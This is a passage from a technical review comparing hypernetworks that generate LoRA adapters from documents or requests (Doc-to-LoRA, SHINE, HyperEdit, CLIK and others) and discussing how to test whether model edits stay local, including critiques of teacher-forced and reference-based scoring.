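Doc-to-LoRA adds this adapter to one matrix per layer. Besides attention, each layer of the model has an MLP block, which expands the token's vector, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to its original size. The matrix that does the shrinking is called the down-projection. (ROME also edits a feed-forward layer, another name for an MLP block.) In Gemma-2-2B the down-projection takes 9,216 numbers as input and gives 2,304 as output, and there are 26 layers. The adapter's size is therefore

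- per layer: 8 × (9,216 + 2,304) = 92,160 numbers
- for the whole model: 26 × 92,160 = 2,396,160 numbers.

At two bytes per parameter, the adapter takes up about 4.8 megabytes. The generator has 309 million trainable parameters, about 130 times as many as the adapter. Raising the rank to 16 doubles the adapter's size. It also improved the SQuAD score, relative to the open-book score, from 0.814 to 0.896. The relative score rose from 0.655 to 0.711 on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic, but fell slightly on ROPES, which tests applying background knowledge.

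Doc-to-LoRA splits a long document into equal chunks of up to about 8,000 tokens and generates an adapter for each chunk separately. It then stacks the rows of the A factors and places the B factors side by side. Multiplying the stacked factors gives

BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K,

so joining the chunks amounts to adding their updates. A document of four chunks gets an adapter of rank up to 32, with about 9.6 million numbers. The generator never processes two chunks together, so a fact that depends on both has to emerge from the sum. To make the updates easier to combine, Charakorn and colleagues trained for 80,000 steps on undivided texts and then for 20,000 steps in which they split about half the texts into two to eight chunks.

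Chunking works very well for finding a single fact. In a simplified experiment, a four-digit number was hidden in filler text. The generator trained on texts of at most 256 tokens and eight chunks, but accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 40 chunks of 1,024 tokens. Real documents of up to 32,000 tokens were harder. Scores, as a fraction of those of a model with the document in its prompt (truncated where necessary), were about 0.86 on 2WikiMultihopQA but only 0.48 on MultiFieldQA and 0.53 on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers.

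For the training data, Charakorn and colleagues took about 900 million tokens of educational web pages and added the texts of four question-answering collections, including SQuAD, DROP and ROPES. After they removed passages longer than 10,000 characters, about 3.2 million texts remained. They had a larger model, Gemma-3-12B, write ten questions for each web page in two rounds of five, with harder questions in the second round. They instructed it to write questions "highly specific to the information provided in the context". They discarded the larger model's answers and had Gemma-2-2B answer each question with the text in its prompt. At each token of the answer, they stored the scores of the 16 most likely tokens and used these as the teacher's probabilities.

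The question-answering collections did not matter much. Without them, the score rose slightly on SQuAD and ROPES and fell from 0.655 to 0.574 on DROP. Training took about five days on eight H200 GPUs, and a different base model requires a new generator.

The encoder can be a different model from the one that receives the adapter. Charakorn and colleagues trained another version, still on text alone, that used the activations of Gemma-3-4B, a model that can also process images. They then gave this version photographs. Gemma-2-2B, which cannot process images, chose the right label out of ten for 75% of them, using only the information in the adapter. On text, changing the encoder lowered the SQuAD score from 0.814 to 0.705.

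### SHINE: the base model as encoder

SHINE also uses the base model to encode the document, but with an extra rank-128 adapter attached. Liu and colleagues train this adapter together with the generator and keep the base weights frozen. They append 148 learned "memory" vectors to the document and run everything through the adapted model, Qwen3-8B. The memory vectors collect information from the document as they pass through the 36 layers. The generator uses only these vectors, taken from every layer. When the model later answers questions, the generated adapter replaces the encoding adapter.

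The number 148 comes from the size of the adapter. SHINE generates A and B for every linear matrix in each layer's attention and MLP blocks. At rank 8, that takes 606,208 numbers per layer, which exactly fill 148 vectors of length 4,096. The whole adapter has about 21.8 million numbers. Liu and colleagues chose this match so that no stage between the encoder and the adapter would be narrower than the adapter itself. They consider such a bottleneck the main weakness of Text-to-LoRA.

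A small four-layer transformer then processes the memory vectors, which form a grid of 36 layers by 148 positions. SHINE alternates between comparing vectors at the same position across layers and comparing vectors within the same layer. Each step takes fewer than 0.8 million pairs, while comparing every vector with every other would take about 28 million. Finally, SHINE cuts the resulting vectors into pieces and reshapes them directly into A and B. By Liu and colleagues' formula, the trainable parts are about 17% of the base model's size.

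Comparing across layers allows information from late layers to influence the adapters of early ones. Doc-to-LoRA can't do this, because it generates each layer's adapter from that layer's input alone. Liu and colleagues point out that in backpropagation, too, the update to an early layer depends on the layers after it. The argument is plausible, but their ablation gives it little support. A version that made comparisons only within layers learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good. Taking memory vectors from all layers instead of just the last clearly mattered, as did using a transformer instead of a stack of linear layers. Raising the rank of the encoder's adapter from 8 to 128 also helped, reducing the perplexity of the reproduced text from 1.63 to 1.32 when measured 40% of the way through the first training stage.

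SHINE trains in two stages. The first uses six billion tokens of ordinary text and two equally frequent tasks. In reconstruction, the model gets a special command and the generated adapter, and has to reproduce the whole document:

loss = −log p(c | command, adapter from c).

In completion, the generator gets the document without its last 10% to 30%, and the model has to produce the whole document, including the missing end. The second stage uses questions, and the loss is the negative log-probability of a reference answer when the model has the question and the adapter but not the document. About three-quarters of the data for the first part of this stage came from a set that Liu and colleagues built from web search passages. Another model, Qwen-Flash, wrote 15 questions and answers for each text, ten about specific details and five about the general idea.

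After this training, SHINE's F1 score on SQuAD, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 63.6 closed-book (without the passage in the prompt). The unadapted model scored 22.0 closed-book and 86.8 open-book (with the passage). Generative Adapter scored 70.3 on SQuAD, higher than SHINE, but only 40.8 to SHINE's 59.0 on HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from several passages. On MS MARCO, SHINE scored 40.7, above the open-book model's 34.2, probably because it had learned the style of the reference answers from MS MARCO examples in its training data.

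The main version of SHINE accepts at most 1,150 tokens. For longer documents, Liu and colleagues built a variant that handles chunks in order. It generates two adapters for each chunk, one to keep and one to attach to the encoder before it processes the next chunk. This lets the adapters for later chunks depend on earlier text, unlike in Doc-to-LoRA. On a long version of HotpotQA, the variant scored 32.7, above the unadapted model's 27.0 but far below the 55.9 reached with the document in the prompt. Liu and colleagues attribute this shortfall to too little training.

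### How the designs compare

| | HyperEdit | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoded | Instruction and passage | Document | Document |
| Encoder | Separate frozen sentence encoder | Frozen base model | Base model with a trained rank-128 adapter |
| What the generator receives | One vector | Every token's vector, layer by layer | 148 memory vectors from each layer |
| Factors generated | A only | A and B | A and B |
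| Where the update is added | Attention projections | MLP down-projections | All linear matrices |
| Rank | 8 | 8 per chunk | 8 |
| Text in the prompt when the model answers | Yes | No | No |
| What the loss rewards | The correct revision, with extra weight on changed words | The model's own open-book answers | The document itself, then reference answers |

HyperEdit can use a single vector because its model still receives the text as input. Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE must store names, dates and numbers in the weights, so they keep far more detail about the document and generate both factors.

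The choice of loss affects the adapted model's writing style as well as its knowledge. Charakorn and colleagues compared Doc-to-LoRA with Generative Adapter on Mistral-7B, which tends to give long answers even when instructed not to. With the passage in its prompt, Mistral's answers contained 91.9% of the correct words, but only 44.3% of the words in its answers were correct. Doc-to-LoRA's figures were 83.5% and 44.7%, so distillation preserved the model's wordiness along with most of the facts. Generative Adapter, which learns from reference answers, got 64.3% and 65.2%. Its answers were shorter and missed more of the facts, yet it had the highest F1 score of the three. A comparison based on F1 alone would therefore favour training on short reference answers.

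These systems used different base models, training texts and adapter sizes, so their published scores don't show which architecture is better. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE under matched conditions as baselines for their own generator, CLIK. All three adapted Qwen3-4B, trained on the same questions and answers about web pages, and generated rank-16 adapters for all three matrices of each MLP block. When the prompt asked for short answers, the average F1 across six question-answering tests was 13.6 for Doc-to-LoRA, 21.2 for SHINE and 30.0 for CLIK, compared with an open-book average of 50.4.

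Doc-to-LoRA's score is below the unadapted model's closed-book average of about 17. But on SQuAD its answers contained 79.1% of the correct words, compared with 89.6% open-book, so it had stored much of the content and its long answers lowered its score. CLIK also had the advantage of about three times the training compute of either baseline. Enlarging SHINE's generator to match CLIK's parameter count raised its average to 25.3, while enlarging Doc-to-LoRA's made almost no difference.

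Zhong and colleagues also tested how much the parts of an adapter need to be coordinated. Like SHINE, CLIK makes comparisons both across and within layers when generating an adapter. Removing the comparisons across layers lowered the average score from 30.0 to 27.6, and removing those within layers lowered it to 19.8. Without either, the score was 11.4, even though the generator had about the same number of parameters. These results support Liu and colleagues' view that generating the pieces independently is a mistake, and agree with their ablation, in which coordination within a layer mattered more than the flow from late layers to early ones.

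### Questions about anything else

Every question in Doc-to-LoRA's training data is about the document that produced the adapter, so its objective has no penalty like MEND's for changing the model's outputs on unrelated inputs. An adapter generated from a document about a bridge could help the model answer questions about the bridge but make it worse at questions about football, and the training loss would be the same as if the football answers had not changed. Football questions appear in training only with adapters made from texts about football.

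Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that Doc-to-LoRA isn't trained to retain what the model already knows, and they suspect it learns to treat every question as being about the document. The model scored lower with adapters generated from irrelevant texts than with no adapter. The researchers suggest adding questions unrelated to the document to the training data.

In Doc-to-LoRA's objective, the teacher always has the document in its prompt. An irrelevant document can distract a model, so if questions unrelated to the document were added to the training data without changing the teacher's prompt, the student would learn to reproduce the distraction. To preserve the original behaviour, the teacher would have to answer those questions without the document, as in MEND's penalty.

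An ℓ1 penalty may indirectly limit Doc-to-LoRA's side effects. Zhong and colleagues, who worked from the official code, trained with this penalty, although the objective in Charakorn and colleagues' paper doesn't include it. The penalty grows with the absolute size of the numbers in the generated adapter, and smaller updates tend to have smaller side effects. But it depends only on those numbers, so it penalizes a change that helps with the document as much as an equally large change that harms an unrelated answer.

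SHINE also has no loss term that compares the adapted model with the original on other topics. Its losses cover only reproducing the document and answering questions about it. HyperEdit's loss lacks this comparison too, but this matters less because each request gets a new adapter, and an adapter made for one revision can do little harm elsewhere if the operator removes it afterwards. Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE adapters are meant to stay in place while users ask further questions, so any effect on other topics will reach those users.

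The structure of the adapters could add to the problem. Zhong and colleagues swapped parts of CLIK's adapters between documents. Swapping the A factors of the down-projections lowered the SQuAD score only from 46.3 to 44.9, while swapping the B factors lowered it to 8.1. They caution that the same update can be split into A and B in many ways, so the swap alone doesn't prove that the document's content is in B. But they then trained a version that generates only the B factors of the down-projections and shares everything else across documents, the reverse of HyperEdit's arrangement. It averaged 26.4, compared with 30.0 for the full version, while generating one-fourteenth as many numbers.

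A determines which inputs trigger an update, so if all documents share the same A, an input that triggers one document's adapter will trigger every other document's too, and only the resulting change will differ. Such a generator could still limit the effect on unrelated questions by choosing B to change little for them, but only to the extent that the 16 numbers A computes distinguish those questions from relevant ones. This is an inference from CLIK's structure, and nobody has run the same exchange on Doc-to-LoRA or SHINE.

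## Choosing between one fixed adapter and a new one for each request

A generator takes days to train before it produces its first adapter, so it is worth training only if it outperforms simpler options. For similar, recurring tasks, such as revising text, the simpler option is one fixed adapter for every request. For a new document, it is an adapter trained on that document alone, which takes minutes. Once trained, a generator produces an adapter far faster than that. In several experiments, however, generators are only slightly more accurate than a single fixed adapter, and the size of the improvement seems to depend on how varied the requests are.

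### How often the update changes

| The update changes with each | Stored | Computed at use | Open to inspection beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One adapter | Only BAx | The exact weights that every user will get |
| Document | The generator, plus an adapter or the text for each document | One generator pass when the document arrives, then only BAx | Each document's adapter, once it exists |
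| Question | The generator | One generator pass per question | The generator's behaviour on sample questions |
| Token | A small controller and fixed factors A and B | New multipliers each time the model runs | A and B, but not the multipliers |

Some systems fall between these rows. *Code2LoRA* (2026) generates one adapter for a whole code repository from a single vector that summarises millions of tokens. A router picks from stored adapters for each question, so the update changes without a new adapter being generated.

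The last column matters most for locality. With a fixed adapter, an operator can run thousands of unrelated questions through the same edited weights that users will get. The operator can also do this with an adapter made for a document, but must repeat the tests for every document, and they take far longer than generating the adapter. If each question gets its own adapter, the operator can't test the weights for the next question because they don't exist yet. The operator can only test a sample of the generator's adapters, and a good average doesn't rule out a few bad ones. However, each adapter is used for only one answer, so a bad one doesn't affect the others.

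Because HyperEdit keeps B fixed, an operator can work out in advance the directions in which a layer's output can move, but not how far it will move or for which inputs.

### HyperEdit against a fixed adapter

Zeng and colleagues compared three versions of their text-revision system. Their main measure, Diff-BLEU, scores from 0 to 1 how well short word sequences in the model's changes match those in the correct revision. DSL stands for domain-specific languages, such as those used for database queries.

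| Version | Code | LaTeX | DSL | Wikipedia | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed adapter | 0.0497 | 0.1278 | 0.0356 | 0.3617 | 0.1437 |
| Generated adapter | 0.0504 | 0.1339 | 0.0521 | 0.3423 | 0.1447 |
| Generated adapter, extra loss on changed words | 0.0492 | 0.1706 | 0.0535 | 0.3527 | 0.1565 |

Generating the adapter raised the overall score by 0.0010, and adding the loss on changed words raised it by another 0.0118, about 92% of the total improvement. That loss doesn't need a hypernetwork, so a fixed adapter could be trained with it too. Zeng and colleagues didn't report such a version, and we don't know whether it would also have reached 0.1565.

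Even the gain of 0.0010 is doubtful. Zeng and colleagues sampled the model's outputs with some randomness and give no error bars, so a difference this small could be chance. On Wikipedia text the score fell from 0.3617 to 0.3423, though they describe this as a gain. The fixed adapter's scores match those of FineEdit-Pro, an earlier model by some of the same researchers, to four decimal places in all ten columns of the results. Zeng and colleagues state that the three versions used identical settings, but if they copied the FineEdit-Pro scores instead of training a new baseline, other differences in training could explain the gain.

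A simpler change, enlarging the input window to 4,096 tokens and no longer cutting off long texts, raised the overall score from 0.1565 to 0.1870, about thirty times the gain from generating the adapter.

HyperEdit had a bigger lead when the model had to carry out several instructions in a row, scoring 0.2479 to FineEdit-Pro's 0.2093. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to using a new adapter in each round, but they didn't test the hypernetwork and the loss separately here. HyperEdit took only slightly longer, at 53.8 seconds per request against 53.2 for FineEdit-Pro, because most of that time is spent writing the revision. Peak memory rose from 10.6 to 18.7 gigabytes.

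It is also unclear how much the generated updates differ from one another. The generated A factors vary with the kind of text, but their products with B, which the layers add, overlap considerably in Zeng and colleagues' plots. *Latent Merger* (2026) found that adapters from a hypernetwork share a much stronger common direction than adapters trained directly, so part of each new adapter may in effect be fixed.

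One way to test whether tailoring adapters to each request helps is to swap them between requests and measure how much performance gets worse. Swapping raised the average error of *AdaCast* (2026), a system that generates adapters for forecasting time series. Zeng and colleagues report no such test for HyperEdit.

### Doc-to-LoRA against training on each document

The case for a generator is stronger when each request brings new information, because no adapter trained in advance can contain it. Charakorn and colleagues compared Doc-to-LoRA with ordinary context distillation on 100 SQuAD examples, using rank-8 adapters for both. Scores are fractions of the open-book score, and times include generating any practice questions.

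| Method | Score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.988 | 8.8 s |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.866 | 0.09 s |
| Distillation, 100 generated questions | 0.650 | 631 s |
| Distillation, 50 generated questions | 0.601 | 312 s |
| Distillation, 20 generated questions | 0.506 | 129 s |

Distilling on the test question shows that a rank-8 adapter can hold the answer to one question, but it doesn't show that one adapter could hold the answers to every question about the passage. It also isn't a practical method, since anyone who knows the question in advance could ask it with the passage in the prompt.

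Distillation was still improving at 100 questions, and Charakorn and colleagues expect it to outperform Doc-to-LoRA with hundreds or thousands. Going from 50 to 100 questions raised its score by about 0.05. If every further doubling added as much, distillation would need about 2,100 questions and nearly four hours per passage to match Doc-to-LoRA. This rough estimate is probably low, because the gains were already shrinking.

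The size of the gap also varies between tests. In another comparison on SQuAD, distillation with 20 questions scored 0.689 and Doc-to-LoRA 0.814. On long documents, distillation with only 25 questions won one test out of three:

| Test | Doc-to-LoRA | Distillation, 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.857 | 0.745 |
| QASPER | 0.534 | 0.480 |
| MultiFieldQA | 0.481 | 0.528 |

In these tests, distillation took about seven to eight minutes per document, while Doc-to-LoRA took about 0.2 seconds. Distillation also used 46 to 60 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with 12 to 31 gigabytes for Doc-to-LoRA, or under 5 when it generated the adapter one layer at a time.

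How many documents does it take to repay the cost of training the generator? Five days on eight GPUs is 960 GPU-hours, or roughly 1,000. Compared with distillation on 100 questions, each document saves about 631 seconds of GPU time, so the break-even point is

1,000 × 3,600 s / 631 s ≈ 5,700 documents.

This calculation leaves out producing the training data, which included tens of millions of generated questions, and any failed training runs. The break-even point is about 28,000 documents compared with distillation using 20 questions, but about 270 compared with the four-hour distillation that might match Doc-to-LoRA's accuracy. The count starts again with each new base model.

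A company with a few hundred stable manuals could therefore spend less by distilling each one overnight. A service that must adapt the model to a user's document while the user waits can't use distillation, however many documents it handles, because distilling with even 20 questions takes two minutes. Someone who can download a trained generator for the right base model doesn't have to pay to train one.

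The document can also stay in the prompt, which requires no training and by definition scores 1 on this scale. But the model then needs extra memory for each question. In Charakorn and colleagues' hidden-number experiment, a 128,000-token text took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory in the prompt and less than 50 megabytes in an adapter.

### Varied questions favour generated adapters

A question alone supplies no new facts, so an adapter generated from it can only change how the model uses information already stored in its weights. In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, Khan, Ramji and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps by training an adapter generator, a fixed adapter and a fully fine-tuned model on the same 1.3 million examples from mathematics, programming, science and medicine. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on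 seven other benchmarks.

| Method | Gemma3 1B | Llama3.2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 22.4 | 34.0 | 45.4 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| Fixed adapter | 18.7 | 25.2 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 60.6 |
| Generated adapter | 17.7 | 23.3 | 41.3 | 47.4 | 61.4 |
| Generated adapter, trained with noise | 21.1 | 27.1 | 48.4 | 50.5 | 61.5 |

The plain generator did worse than the fixed adapter on three models and slightly better on two, although it had 192 to 245 million parameters and the fixed adapter had 4 to 11 million. The generator trained with noise beat the fixed adapter on all five models. This version predicts a range of adapters for each question, trains on random draws from that range, and uses the average when tested. Khan and colleagues think the noise makes the generator less sensitive to small errors in the weights. They didn't train a fixed adapter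 with similar noise, so the gain may come more from the noise than from having a new adapter for each question.

Another version, which mixes 50 stored adapters in proportions chosen for each question, scored even higher, at 31.3% on Gemma and 65.3% on Qwen3 4B. But the stored adapters had already been trained for three rounds on the same data before the mixer was trained for one round.

Extra computation can also make up for a fixed adapter's disadvantage. Khan and colleagues had the model answer each question 32 times and took the most common answer. With the fixed adapter, the answers varied because the model chose its words with some randomness, while the generator produced a different random adapter for each answer. The generator led by 4.0 points on Qwen3 1.7B and 0.1 on Gemma, but trailed by 1.8 on Qwen3 4B.

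Khan and colleagues' clearest evidence for generating adapters comes from varying the number of subject areas in the training data from 4 to 512. On new questions from the training areas, the generator consistently beat a single shared adapter. On unfamiliar areas, the shared adapter was competitive when the training data covered few areas but fell behind as the number grew. This makes sense because a single adapter has to compromise among all the questions it serves, and the compromise gets worse as the questions become less alike.

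A task may not need a new adapter for every question. Khan and colleagues generated adapters from half the questions in each benchmark, averaged them into one fixed adapter, and used it on the other half. It remained effective, which means much of what the generator learned applies to a whole task. An operator could generate an adapter from a sample of typical questions, test it, and keep using it.

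Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MoEGen*, also found a larger benefit on more varied data. Their system stores eight short vectors of 32 numbers each. For every input it picks two of them and generates an A factor from each, then blends the two; B stays the same for all inputs. They first trained it on eight sets of commonsense questions:

| Base model | Ordinary LoRA | Best fixed method | MoEGen |
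|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 77.6% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.8% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.4% | 89.1% | 89.9% |

MoEGen's lead over ordinary LoRA reaches 7.1 points, but it shrinks to between 0.8 and 2.4 points against better ways of training a fixed update. The lead was wider when the researchers trained one model on four dissimilar tasks: two kinds of medical question, summaries of patients' questions and summaries of laws. On Llama-3-8B, MoEGen averaged 61.5%, compared with 55.3% for the best competitor, which chooses among stored adapters. A version with a single generator and no choice of vectors still reached 59.8%, so most of the lead didn't depend on that choice. Processing an input took about 25 milliseconds.

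A stricter control would use the same generator but give it the same input for every question. This would test whether some of MoEGen's advantage comes from how it builds A rather than from changing A for each question.

### Using a generator to teach a fixed body of facts

A generator might also be a better way to teach a model a fixed set of facts, even if nobody needs a new adapter for each request. *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026) compares a generator with LoRA and full fine-tuning on 1.25 million questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Some questions need one fact and others a chain of up to four. In training, the generator turns four facts, one of them relevant to the question, into a rank-4 adapter. The LoRA baseline has rank 16.

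Dhankhar and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (up to 7 billion for full fine-tuning) and fitted curves of the form

loss = a × T^b,

where T is the number of parameters in the language model. A more negative exponent b means that loss falls faster as the model grows. The held-out subjects were philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering.

| Test questions | Generator | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
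|---|---|---|---|
| Same subjects as in training | −0.226 | −0.250 | −0.249 |
| Held-out subjects | −0.184 | −0.151 | −0.183 |
| Held-out subjects, reworded | −0.107 | −0.083 | −0.069 |
| Held-out subjects, multiple choice | −0.171 | −0.119 | −0.101 |

Doubling the model's size cuts the loss on reworded questions by about 7% with the generator, 6% with LoRA and 5% with full fine-tuning. Dhankhar and colleagues conclude that the generator's advantage on unfamiliar material grows with model size.

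But the exponent measures how quickly the loss falls as models grow, not how low it is. In the fitted curves for the training subjects, LoRA has the lower loss at every size tested. The loss is about 0.56 for LoRA and 0.61 for the generator at 1.5 billion parameters, and about 0.32 and 0.37 at 14 billion. Each curve is fitted to only four or five models, so the difference between exponents of −0.184 and −0.183 is not meaningful.

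A more serious problem is that it's unclear what the generator receives during the test. Dhankhar and colleagues write that no method can use the body of facts during the test, but they also describe the adapters as conditioned on the injected facts at inference. The facts behind the test questions don't appear in the training data. If the generator receives one of these facts with each question, it has information that the fine-tuned models lack, and its better results on unfamiliar subjects are much less surprising.

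The generator is also large, and it grows with the language model because it has to output larger matrices. It has 310 million parameters for the smallest language model and 2.8 billion for the largest. The widest generator tested had 2.5 billion parameters and was used with a language model of 1.5 billion. Enlarging the language model reduced the loss much faster than enlarging the generator. None of these experiments tested single edits made on request, so they are more relevant to how to train a fixed adapter than to whether to replace one.

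### Changing the update while the model runs

Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *Ouroboros*, compared fixed and input-dependent updates in a very unusual model. They removed 19 of the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B and ran one of the remaining layers several times in a row to make up for the loss. That layer has an adapter whose A and B come from the weights of the removed layers and never change. Between them is a list of 32 multipliers δ, which sets the strength of each rank-one part:

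update = B diag(δ) A.

In one version, a small controller network computes δ from the average of the current token vectors, so the update depends on the text. The static version learns one δ for each pass through the layer and uses it for every text. A model runs once for each token it generates, so the controller's update could change with each new token.

| Passes through the layer | Training loss, controller | Training loss, static |
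|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.082 | 6.519 |
| 4 | 5.075 | 5.246 |
| 8 | 5.080 | 5.119 |

Without either kind of update, the shortened model's training loss was 8.975. With one pass, the controller does much better than the static version, but it has about 700,000 parameters, while the static version has only 224 adjustable multipliers (32 for each of seven matrices). With eight passes, the static version has 1,792 multipliers and does almost as well as the controller. The controller may have another advantage in training. Jaber and Jaber describe the average as covering the whole passage, including words the model has yet to predict, so δ could contain information about them.

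The improvement didn't carry over to new text. On 12 held-out passages, the model with the controller had a loss of 5.961, worse than 5.690 for the shortened model without it and 1.683 for the full Qwen model. Jaber and Jaber blame the later layers, which were frozen and couldn't adjust to the changed vectors. They give no held-out score for the static version, so the experiment doesn't show whether adapting to the input helps on new text.

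## Testing whether an edit stayed local

It makes sense to test locality first on individual questions, then on ordinary text, and finally on general benchmarks, because each step covers more of the model's behaviour in less detail. The scoring method matters as much as the inputs, because several common methods give high scores to edits that changed a great deal.

### Questions near the scope and far from it

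A near question shares something with the request. For the edit that named Opel as the maker of the Astra, "Who makes the Golf?" and "When did the Astra go on sale?" are near questions, while questions about football or chemistry are far. Near questions catch most of the damage from single-fact edits, as CounterFact's neighbouring subjects did for MEND, but they miss damage to topics that nobody connected with the request. Far questions can cover only a small fraction of everything else. If an edit ruins one unrelated fact in 200, a random sample of 100 questions has a 61% chance of missing all the ruined facts. It takes about 600 questions to reduce that chance to 5%.

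Many tests compare the edited model's answers with stored reference answers. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked this method by asking an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of the zsRE dataset's unrelated questions. Only about 33% of its answers matched the reference. For the other two-thirds, the test compares the edited model's answers with reference answers that the model didn't give even before the edit.

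CounterFact's test has a different weakness, because it only checks whether the old answer is still more probable than the edit's new one. Suppose an edit changes one person's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to MIT, and the test prompt is about a colleague who still works at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The correct employer's probability could fall from 60% to 5% because Stanford is now the more likely answer, and the edit would still pass as long as MIT's probability stayed below 5%.

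Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with the original at the last token of the question, just before the answer begins. They compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions at that point and the overlap between their most likely next tokens. The table shows some of their results for 2,000 simultaneous edits on zsRE. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and AdaEdit is a recent method in the same family. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns are for unrelated questions.

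| Editor | Edits that succeeded | Reference tokens matched | Whole references matched | Same first token as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 38.6 | 0.2 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 92.3 | 43.3 | 5.1 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.8 | 45.3 | 6.8 | 32.6 |
| AdaEdit | 92.7 | 48.0 | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| RLEdit | 71.0 | 36.7 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

RLEdit did almost no harm and AdaEdit improved the model when judged by reference tokens. But RLEdit changed the first token of the answer to 98% of unrelated questions, and AdaEdit changed it for 86%. Some of these changes may be in format. The edits all teach short, bare answers, so an edited model may open with "Hugo" where the original opened with "The". That would also explain why the edited models match more whole references. This is an inference, but the first-token measure counts a change of phrasing the same as a change of fact, and it doesn't cover the rest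 of the answer. Comparing the meaning of full answers from the original and edited models would help distinguish changes of phrasing from changes of fact.

The older scores are also insensitive. MEMIT has a setting that controls how strongly it protects other facts, and Liu and colleagues varied it by a factor of 10,000. On CounterFact questions, the score based on old and new answers fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while the share of unchanged first tokens fell from 95.4% to 74.1% and the divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.552.

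Some newer work uses these measures. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports both divergence and overlap alongside the conventional score. *MuEdit* (November 2026) still defines locality as the accuracy of the model's top prediction on unrelated prompts.

### Let the model write its own answer

The token scores in the table come from teacher forcing. The tester gives the model the question together with the correct answer and checks, at each position in the answer, whether the model's top prediction is the correct next token. A wrong prediction can't affect later ones, because each prediction is based on the correct preceding tokens.

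If the reference answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and each word counts as one token, a model that would have started with "Illinois" gets the first word wrong. Given "Massachusetts", it will then probably predict the other three words correctly and score 75%, whatever the question was. On zsRE, the score barely depends on whether the model knows the answer. Liu and colleagues found that the unedited model matched 40.6% of reference tokens when its own answer agreed with the reference and 37.6% when it didn't.

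Errors also build up when a model generates each token from its own earlier output. If it gets each of five tokens right 90% of the time when the earlier ones are correct, its token accuracy under teacher forcing is 90%. But it generates the whole answer correctly only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much success scores depend on the way answers are produced and graded. They took 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and made one edit at a time to correct the model's wrong answers. Under the usual scoring, edits succeed about 96% of the time. But when Llama-2-7B-chat wrote its own answers and another model graded them, the average success rate across six editing methods was 38.5%.

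The table below shows the effect of changing one part of the scoring at a time to find the cause, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. GRACE and WISE are editors that store new facts outside the model's main weights.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
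| With a task instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Model writes its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A judge grades the answer as a whole | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

The usual scoring cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. Removing this cutoff, the last change, accounts for 40% to 53% of the total drop for fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT. Without the cutoff, the edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. Yang and colleagues told the judge to mark repeated answers as wrong, so part of this drop comes from models that have the new fact but repeat themselves.

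Teacher forcing can inflate locality too. After 1,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, WISE's locality score was 74.3% under the usual teacher-forced scoring and 10.4% when the model wrote its own answers. After a single edit, the gap was smaller for ROME (98.2% against 92.0%) but large for fine-tuning (91.7% against 61.0%). These locality questions were a random sample from zsRE, so most were unrelated to the edits. Teacher forcing can also lower the score, as it did for WISE after single edits on CounterFact, where locality was 84.7% with teacher forcing and 93.1% when the model wrote its own answers.

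*KLOD* (2026), an editing method from August, compares the edited model with the original on unrelated prompts, as a locality test should. But it still gives both models the earlier tokens of a stored answer, rather than letting each continue from its own output.

A locality score also needs a success score beside it, because an editor that does nothing is perfectly local. In Yang and colleagues' test of 1,000 successive edits, GRACE kept 100% locality on all three models, but only about 2% of its edits worked.

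### Divergence on ordinary text

Test questions cover only what someone thought to ask about. Running the original and edited models on the same ordinary text and computing the divergence between their next-token distributions at every token covers much more, and it needs no reference answers.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested whether a very small edit stayed local. They had split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into rank-one pieces. Like a rank-one adapter, each piece reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. One piece responds mainly to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes, so that the model would follow that character with the letter "o" and turn every emoticon into a surprised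 face. To stay local, the edit should not affect the many other uses of colons and semicolons.

They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and the 20 after each emoticon, and separately on other text sampled from the whole dataset, excluding tokens where the edited piece matters. For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters on the same matrix to make the same change, using either 10 or 947 examples. Each example was an emoticon with its 40 surrounding tokens, and the training loss penalised any divergence on those 40.

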